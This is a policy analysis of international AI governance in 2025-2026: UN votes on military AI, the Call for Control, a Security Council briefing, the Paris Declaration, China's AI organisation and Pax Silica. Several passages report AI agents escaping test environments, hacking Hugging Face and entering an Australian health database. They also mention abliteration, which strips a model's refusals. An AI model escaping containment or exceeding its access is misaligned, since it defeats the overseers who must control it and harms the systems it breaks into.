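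The 164 votes do not show that the claim was true, because the resolution did not call for a binding treaty and only 42 states had said at the time that they were ready to negotiate. A year later, roughly 100 countries wanted binding rules. That is a narrow majority of the UN's 193 members and, if most of those countries belong to the convention, a large majority of its 128 members. This is decent support for the claim, though not for a wider one.

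Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by moving to the Assembly, where a majority decides, or by negotiating outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues cite two precedents for negotiating outside the UN, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Willing states wrote both without the largest military powers. Such a treaty would bind only its parties, and the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Most states said in 2025 that they still preferred the convention, at least until the group's mandate ended in 2026.

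### The nuclear vote and the critics

The Assembly was most divided on Mexico's resolution, in which it demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them, including any that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained. Many of the remaining abstainers are allies of nuclear-armed states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The only other opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

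Some of the opponents accept human control. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle. A government can make such a promise itself and still object to other governments demanding it by majority vote. Some opponents may also have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

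Chomsky distinguishes the literal sense of "the international community", here the General Assembly's majority, from its technical sense, the United States and its allies. The majority demanded human control of nuclear command systems, while the United States and its allies largely voted no or abstained. A minister who said that the international community had called for such control would be describing the position of 118 governments, which the United States, Britain and France opposed.

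That result supports the critics' claim that Western governments often speak for far fewer states than the phrase implies. But describing the division as the West against the rest is only partly accurate, because Russia and North Korea voted with the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and China and India abstained alongside Western allies. Whether a state has nuclear weapons, or relies on an ally that does, predicts these votes much better than whether it is Western. A similar coalition formed in the expert group on autonomous weapons, where China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on confining the talks to "lethal" systems while most states wanted a wider scope. A more accurate criticism would be that powerful states resist rules on their own weapons, whichever bloc they belong to.

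The majority's own claim to speak for the international community is also open to question. The 118 votes amount to 61 per cent of the membership, almost the same share as the scientific panel received in February 2026. On military AI in general, the Assembly came much closer to the "very large and representative majority" that the International Law Commission requires for peremptory norms. The majority in the nuclear vote was also unrepresentative in one important respect, because it included none of the nine states that alone would have to carry out the demand. Its members could answer that a nuclear war started by a faulty system would kill their citizens too, and that no other forum gives them a say in how the nine manage the risk.

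Supporters of the demand have since repeated it. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference at the UN by calling for human control over nuclear weapons because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo.

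## The 2026 calls for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for control of the most capable AI models. Two days later the UN Security Council held a briefing on the subject, and on 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. Catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from discussion at the summits of 2025 and 2026. These events revived that discussion, but involved far fewer governments than the summits had. Only 34 of the UN's 193 members supported the appeal, sat on the Council at the time or signed in Paris.

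Events over the summer had given governments a reason to seek control of frontier AI. In July a group of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, broke out of OpenAI's test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode just as the General Assembly opened, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. People inside the AI companies were also warning about the technology. In *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in.

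### The Call for Control and its supporters

Støre recruited other leaders partly by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that he wrote to Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published the text on the eve of the Assembly's annual leaders' debate.

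The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the wording and the names. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and they addressed demands to three groups:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model. Independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
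2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

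The demands are firmer than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but it is not clear who would carry them out. The Call lists mandatory testing among the things that companies should do, but testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. No leader promised to pass a law. AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) fairly reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures, though the Call does not say who would make them binding. The leaders also referred to capability thresholds without naming any, as the ministers at Seoul had done in 2024.

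Stubb went a little further in the press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). He encouraged UN members to take action to create international bodies with these powers, whereas the Call asks them only to explore the idea.

Norway counted 22 leaders at the launch. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, perhaps counting Finland twice. The table groups the 20 countries by UN regional group.

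| Regional group | Members | Supporters at launch | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 11 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | Estonia, Latvia, Moldova |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 4 | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 54 | 2 | Kenya, South Africa |
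| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0 | |
| Total | 193 | 20 | |

The Wall Street Journal report describes "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers" leading the push for controls. That description fits the leadership, since two Nordic governments wrote the text and the first recruits in the reporters' account were Western too. However, at least six of the 20 countries supporting the Call are outside the West on any definition. Its regional balance is close to that of the military AI text from A Coruña, with the Western and Eastern European groups supplying about seven in ten of the countries in both cases.

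The 20 supporters represent the world's regions better than its population. They have roughly 490 million people, about 6 per cent of humanity, because none has more than 100 million inhabitants. The countries at Bletchley had more than half of the world's people. None of the 20 hosts any of the few companies with the strongest models.

The leaders did not claim to speak for anyone else. They signed by name and title, and used "we" to mean themselves. The Call does not use the phrase "the international community." The leaders asked "UN member states" to consider an institution, which left its creation to a larger group than their own, and they invited other leaders to sign. The Finnish press release described the aim a little more grandly, as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control.

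The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. These absences probably mean different things. France was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on AI, and France, Britain and Japan all signed a declaration in November that cites the Call with approval. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency, so he may have preferred not to join somebody else's initiative. Opposition explains the American absence much better. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency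 Xinhua.

China's position is harder to classify. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework. That is compatible with the Call, which would put its proposed institution under the control of UN members. China's statements at the Security Council two days after the launch give some indication of where the two positions differ.

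### The Security Council's claim to act for everyone

The Security Council has a stronger claim to represent all states than any summit host. Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, states that join the UN give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and agree that it "acts on their behalf" in carrying out this duty. Fifteen governments can therefore act in law for 193, even if the other 178 dislike a decision. Under Article 25, all members must carry out the Council's decisions.

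The Security Council has already used this authority to make general rules about dangerous technology. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Pakistan, which then held an elected seat, voted for the resolution but objected in the debate that a body of fifteen was not representative enough to legislate for the world.

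The Council has five permanent members with vetoes and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The permanent membership "still reflects the geopolitical realities of 1945", according to *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, on an earlier Council debate about AI. In September 2026 the elected members were Bahrain, Colombia, Denmark, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Some of these, such as Liberia and Somalia, seldom appear on lists about frontier AI. India, the world's most populous country, had no seat. Leaders of three members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had supported the Call.

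Article 24 covers what the Council does as a body. The meeting on 23 September was a briefing, at which invited experts report and members respond on behalf of their own governments, so no member was speaking for the 178 states without a seat. The Council's legal authority would have mattered only if the members had gone on to adopt a resolution, and their speeches showed they were far from agreeing on one.

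The Council had discussed AI before. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists formal meetings convened by Britain in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, and a third that South Korea planned for September 2025, in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). But the New York University commentary calls the 2026 briefing the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

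France held the presidency that month and convened the meeting. Because the Council has no general mandate over technology, France had to show that frontier AI belonged on the agenda. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The argument is well chosen because in February the American delegate had urged the UN to concentrate on matters such as peace and security. If AI can help someone make a biological weapon, it is a matter of peace and security and is close to the subject of resolution 1540.

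The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also argued more broadly from the chair that companies must not develop AI capabilities faster than people can understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026). He urged governments to write rules together within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. The weapons argument supports a narrow role for the Council but does not by itself justify a mechanism for governing AI in general, which is the part the United States attacked.

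The four briefers were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face's platform two months earlier. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) summarised the briefers' message as a warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control.

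The briefers' proposals were more specific than most governments' statements. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named three threats, catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, so Bengio must have been giving his own view. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance. A narrow subject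 had also helped governments agree on definite language at Seoul.

Speaking for the United States, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said the speed of progress was no reason to pause. His position was milder in form than in New Delhi, where he had rejected global governance outright. He now accepted dialogue. Concern about global governance also lay behind the American votes against the UN's panel and the 2025 resolution on military AI.

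Russia also opposed international rules, but for different reasons. Its deputy ambassador said that human control of AI was the first priority, but that each state should decide on such controls nationally. He said any dialogue should be intergovernmental and proceed by consensus. Russia had tried to write the same protection for domestic jurisdiction into the Pact for the Future in 2024. With two permanent members opposed, the Council could not have adopted international rules even if the other 13 members had supported them.

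China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position to the Americans. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, for developing countries to have a stronger voice, and for a global framework with broad consensus to be formed soon. He said AI was the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He asked "the international community" to unite, by which he clearly meant all states.

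Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides. His target was more likely American technology policy than Støre and Stubb, because the passage concerns each country's right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. Fu differed from the Call mainly on substance. He favoured better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but Xinhua's summary of his speech does not mention testing before release, access to models for outside evaluators, or verification. For a government with leading AI companies, accepting a central role for the UN is a much smaller concession than allowing foreigners to inspect those companies. In the same speech, Fu welcomed new members to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had founded in Shanghai.

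*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier development seriously. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies would control access to the technology.

The practical worry is that a licence or testing requirement usually costs a newcomer proportionally more than a company that already has the staff and computing power to meet it. If governments slowed development now, the companies already ahead would stay ahead, and most of them are American or Chinese. The Call's supporters often draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, but Pakistan sees that comparison differently, since it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone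 else.

There are answers to Pakistan's objection. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would not affect most developers in poorer countries, and Bengio listed concentration of power among the threats that international agreements should address. The Call itself contains a promise that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. But these answers depend on where governments set the threshold and who carries out the evaluations, so the objection is more relevant to how controls are designed than to whether they should exist.

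### Speeches to the General Assembly

Leaders and ministers discussed AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier. These speeches are the closest thing to a survey of governments in September 2026, since every member may speak. They are also better evidence of what a government wants to emphasise than a vote is, because each government writes its own speech.

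Some governments wanted common rules and a hand in writing them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a technology that will affect every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". President Erdoğan of Türkiye went further and called for a UN convention on AI, a treaty that would bind the states that joined it. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa "must have a stake" in shaping the rules, and tied this to the continent's critical minerals. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo also linked AI to minerals, including cobalt. Countries without AI companies have little say over models, but some supply materials the industry needs, and their governments evidently see this as leverage.

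South Africa and Türkiye had both supported the Call. Neither government saw a conflict between asking for control of frontier AI and asking for a larger voice, and Türkiye wanted a stronger instrument than anything in the Call. Mottley's condition is harder for the Call to meet. The Call proposed that all UN members consider an institution, which gives every state a chance to shape it, but the list of what the institution should do was already complete when most governments first saw it.

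Nigeria and India gave more weight to their freedom to build AI. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering his president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its uses in health, education, farming and government. Nigeria had previously endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm from AI by signing the Bletchley Declaration. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and deployment strategies. He did not object to safety as such, but an international institution with powers of verification would presumably want to examine Indian models as well as American ones.

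Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected government control over innovation, which he said meant "granting some people … the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to limit companies' liability for their agents. His objection would apply as much to rules written by all 193 UN members as to rules written by nine. This puts him closer to the US position than to Nigeria's or India's.

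Most of these speeches were therefore not simply for or against control. Barbados and South Africa were mainly concerned about who writes the rules, while Nigeria and India worried about what the rules would prevent them from doing. Several of the speeches support the claim that the international community wanted frontier AI under control, but the claim leaves out the conditions attached to that support. The claim that the Global South opposed control does not fit Kenya and South Africa, whose presidents had signed the Call.

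### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November. About 50 people, including heads of government, company executives and researchers, took part in person or by video. The Dutch government calls the text the Paris Declaration (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), and the French president's office calls it the Paris Call (*Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). It is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025.

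The Dutch list has nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies on 10 November. It omitted Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and its tenth company was Sakana AI, a Japanese developer not on the Dutch list.

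Five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had supported the Call. The other 15 countries behind the Call did not sign in Paris. They include Germany, although Black Forest Labs is a German company. They also include Kenya and South Africa, which left Sierra Leone as the only African signatory. No Latin American or Eastern European government is on the final list of signatories to either Paris text, and no Latin American government supported the Call. The nine countries have about 340 million people, or 4 per cent of humanity. The meeting was by invitation, so a government's name may be missing only because it was not there.

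It is unclear who the Declaration's opening "we" refers to. The signatories declare a shared interest in safe AI and describe it as a source of progress "for our nations", a phrase that fits a state such as Canada but not a company such as Cohere. They add that no actor can manage the risks alone, "be it a State, a company or an international organization", which puts the three on the same footing. Later passages commit "policy makers, researchers and developers" to a common framework for evaluating models, although no research institution signed the Declaration. Stanciuc reports, however, that LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, is among the research groups supporting the text.

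The ambiguity matters most in the strictest promise, "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", which is to be kept under the oversight of competent national authorities and with independent evaluation. A government ensures compliance by enforcing rules on companies, while a company does so by obeying them. Since both made the promise in the same words, it is unclear who would be at fault if it failed. The most important national authority for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is the American government, which did not sign. If Washington sets no standards, the three companies have little to comply with at home.

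The signatories say that the day's discussions highlighted "three fundamental areas of consensus": the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework; the urgency of results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification; and the need for rigorous evaluation standards. But the discussions included people whose governments or companies did not sign. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part, and it would be surprising if he had agreed to an urgent need for international verification. Macron made a broader claim that day, writing that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers, although some 50 people took part and the Dutch list has 18 signatories. On a modest reading, "consensus" in the Declaration means the common ground that its drafters heard in the room, as with the co-chairs'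 summary of the UN's Global Dialogue in July.

The signatories did not use the phrase "the international community", but they cited earlier efforts for support, crediting the groundwork to the Hiroshima process (a set of principles for generative AI that began in the G7), the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control. The Security Council meeting is an odd precedent for cooperation, since two permanent members had used it to oppose international rules. The list omits the UN's scientific panel, its Global Dialogue and every General Assembly resolution on AI, which are the only processes open to all states. All nine governments could have named them without any downside.

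The Declaration repeats much of what the Call contains, usually in weaker terms.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | No explicit requirement; a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Outside evaluators | Sufficient access to assess risks | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
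| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories see value in common classification and timely sharing |
| Capability thresholds | Trigger for convening states | Not mentioned |
| International body | UN members explore an institution | Signatories see value in exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers commit to mechanisms for it |
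| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Policy makers commit to confidential channels |

Developers took on the clearest duties in the text. They committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to providing mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment goes beyond most earlier international texts, which concentrate on models already on sale. It is directly relevant to the July incident, when the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

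Other duties are much looser than the promise of strict compliance with independent evaluation. Developers support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could continue to. They "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for altering an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and stress the benefits of open models in the same sentence. On internal governance, they "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and of reporting lines that protect researchers. One possible reason for the looser wording is that companies negotiated hardest over the paragraph that applied to them by name.

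### Companies as signatories

At Seoul in 2024, companies made their commitments in a separate document, but in Paris their chief executives signed the same declaration as heads of government. France had used this format before in the 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which states, companies and campaign groups supported. The United States did not join the Paris Call until 2021, under a new administration.

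Companies and governments could sign the Declaration as equals because, like the summit texts, it has no legal force. Companies cannot become parties to a treaty between states. Including them has a clear political advantage. Norway cannot order OpenAI to build a shutdown mechanism, so on this point a promise from OpenAI is worth more than one from Norway. The format also allowed four American companies (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) to sign although their government did not. Only a few of the nine signatory governments have a frontier developer to regulate, so a declaration signed by governments alone would have been mostly advice to companies elsewhere.

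The disadvantage is that the companies helped endorse the standard by which others will judge them. A government that signs a text can in principle answer for it to its voters, while a chief executive answers to owners and investors. Sierra Leone and Microsoft are listed as equals, but Microsoft has far more influence over whether the promises are kept. President Lula of Brazil had complained to the General Assembly in September that a handful of technology companies were promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Russia had told the Security Council that talks on AI should be between governments. Lula wanted the companies regulated and Russia wanted no international controls, but both complaints apply to Paris, where companies signed as parties and the universal process went unmentioned.

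CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Declaration as toothless. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no deadline, penalty, secretariat or common limit on the risk a developer may take. The companies at Seoul at least had a date by which to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders could check who had kept the promise. The closest equivalent in Paris is an agreement to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, but outsiders can't check compliance because the signatories set no date. The Declaration describes its commitments as foundations on which signatories will later build a common framework. That is reasonable for a first step, but the Seoul ministers had taken a similar first step two and a half years earlier and never produced the thresholds that were meant to follow.

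The American absence is unsurprising after the speeches in September, although much of the text would have suited Washington, since it leaves oversight to national authorities and treats an international mechanism only as a question to explore. It is harder to establish why Google, Meta and China were absent. Google and Meta both made voluntary safety promises at Seoul, so they probably don't object to such promises in general. No Chinese company signed the text either. Beijing may have declined, or France may have asked only those governments it expected to agree.

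China's position had not changed two weeks later. At another Security Council debate on 24 November, Fu again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, and opposed stretching the concept of national security, raising technological barriers and inciting "bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The report does not mention the Paris Declaration, whose nine signatories have no army or treaty behind their text and hardly form a bloc. But Fu's preference for the UN gives China an argument against any standard that develops from the declaration, because China and 183 other UN members did not sign it.

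## The China-led AI organisation, the US-China incident channel and the US-led supply-chain pact

Critics usually ask Western governments whom they speak for, but three arrangements made in 2026 raise the same question about other groups. In July, China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation with 28 other states. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. In November, the United States and nine partners, seven of them in Asia or the Middle East, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

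### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's organisation grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the initiative, China objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, asked for a stronger voice for developing countries, and supported talks within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity-building also supported developing countries, but the institution China later proposed was outside the UN.

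Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), he wanted countries to work together so that AI develops "for the good of all", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration. Xi promoted the plan that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, and Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. No country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

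Unlike the summit declarations, the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a beneficial, safe and fair direction "for the benefit of all humanity". The ministry calls the signatories founding members, but the treaty may not yet bind all of them, since some may still have to ratify it.

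The ministry says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but this reveals little about its relationship to the UN, since NATO's members also reaffirmed those purposes in their founding treaty. The UN secretary-general's attendance at the ceremony gave the new body some standing, but the General Assembly did not create it and has no authority over it. China still tells the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. It may intend the UN to discuss rules while the Shanghai body organises practical help. At the conference that followed the ceremony, China's planning commission published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing power and security.

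The ministry's account does not explain how members will vote, who will pay or what members must do. The voting rules matter because they could give China very different amounts of power. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in Beijing a decade earlier, votes depend largely on each member's capital. China has about a quarter of them, enough to block the most important decisions by itself. In the General Assembly, Togo's vote counts for as much as China's. Until China publishes the rules, outsiders cannot tell which model the new organisation resembles.

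China's ministry named only a few of the founders. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so the twenty-ninth is almost certainly China. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to 37, a little under a fifth of the UN's members.

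Thirteen of the 37 are African, one more than endorsed the New Delhi declaration and ten more than signed at Bletchley. Joining an organisation is also a stronger act than endorsing a summit text. The signatories named by the ministry, Reuters and Fudan have about 2.7 billion people, a third of humanity, though more than half of them live in China. The 20 countries whose leaders supported the Call for Control have about 6 per cent of the world's people.

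### Who stayed out of the Chinese organisation

The United States, Canada, Australia and every western European country stayed out of the China-led organisation. By the end of July, 41 of Africa's 54 states had not joined, nor had 29 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. India is not among the signatories that China or Reuters named. Most of the absentees are developing countries, and many had co-sponsored China's resolution two years earlier. Co-sponsorship required almost nothing of them, whereas membership may bring dues, obligations and a complaint from the United States.

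These absences are more informative than a missing name at a summit. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi said a month before the ceremony that all parties were welcome, so few governments can have been absent for lack of an invitation. Some probably needed more time, since eight signed within about two weeks of the founders. Others may have wanted to see the voting rules first. Washington's reasons are easier to guess, because it had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February.

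American pressure may have kept some others away. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had prepared a letter to governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, telling them to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework. The letter came a month after the ceremony, so it cannot explain the absences in July, though it may have discouraged countries from joining later. Many of its recipients were American allies that were unlikely to join anyway.

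Kazakhstan is the exception. It joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in late June, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the Chinese agreement in Shanghai. In September its president also supported the Call for Control. Kazakhstan had already declined to make the choice in the letter, and it has good reason to join every group that will admit it, because it lies between Russia and China and sells minerals to all sides.

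### The US-China incident channel

Ten days before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. At the three-day summit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Each side issued its own statement, and China's was one page long with few details.

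Some experts told the news agency that the steps mattered even without a breakthrough, because working groups could stop problems from escalating. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an effort to make the new stability more durable than the two leaders' personal relationship.

The two governments left out most of what other leaders had asked for that week. The news agency reported no limits on training or releasing models, no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, no outside evaluation and no definition of an AI incident. A model that attacks a foreign power grid would presumably count as one, but it is much less clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about agents that escape from a test and hack an American company, as OpenAI's did in July. Companies would usually learn of such an incident first, and neither government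 had said how it would get the information from them.

The channel also avoids both governments' objections to broader rules. The United States opposes international bodies with authority over AI, which the channel lacks. China objects to "small circles" that exclude it, but it is part of this channel. By the UN panel's count, the two countries together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so a warning between them would cover most of the places where a dangerous model is likely to appear.

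Two states can legitimately make such a deal without consulting the other 191, because it binds only them. The channel sets no rules, so it falls outside the complaints that governments made at the UN that September, such as Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping and Barbados's demand that every state help to shape the rules. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 also bound only those two states, and it probably made other countries safer.

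Third countries still have reason to object to a channel limited to the two powers, because AI incidents affect other countries too. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics, a US-China channel would have warned Canberra only if Washington or Beijing had chosen to pass the message on. The Call for Control, published that same week, had asked governments generally to share reports of serious incidents, and G7 leaders had discussed incident sharing in June. If the two powers decide their own channel is enough, other governments will find it harder to get a wider system.

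The two governments did not claim to act for anyone else on AI. On other subjects, both said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country should charge a toll on international waterways, a reference to the Strait of Hormuz. Two governments can therefore use a bilateral statement to tell other states what to do without claiming to represent them.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

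Pax Silica is an American initiative, coordinated by the State Department, to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of computer chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes its aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

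Seven countries signed the first Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) gives this list. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories, but Asia Times reported that both attended without signing and described India as "notably excluded". Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, attended as a special guest.

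By the end of June 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories. The ten newest were the EU, three of its member states (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), Kazakhstan, and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Three weeks later the Chinese organisation signed up Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The European Commission, which signed for the EU, described the declaration's aim as better coordination among "trusted allies and partners" (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, European Commission, 2026).

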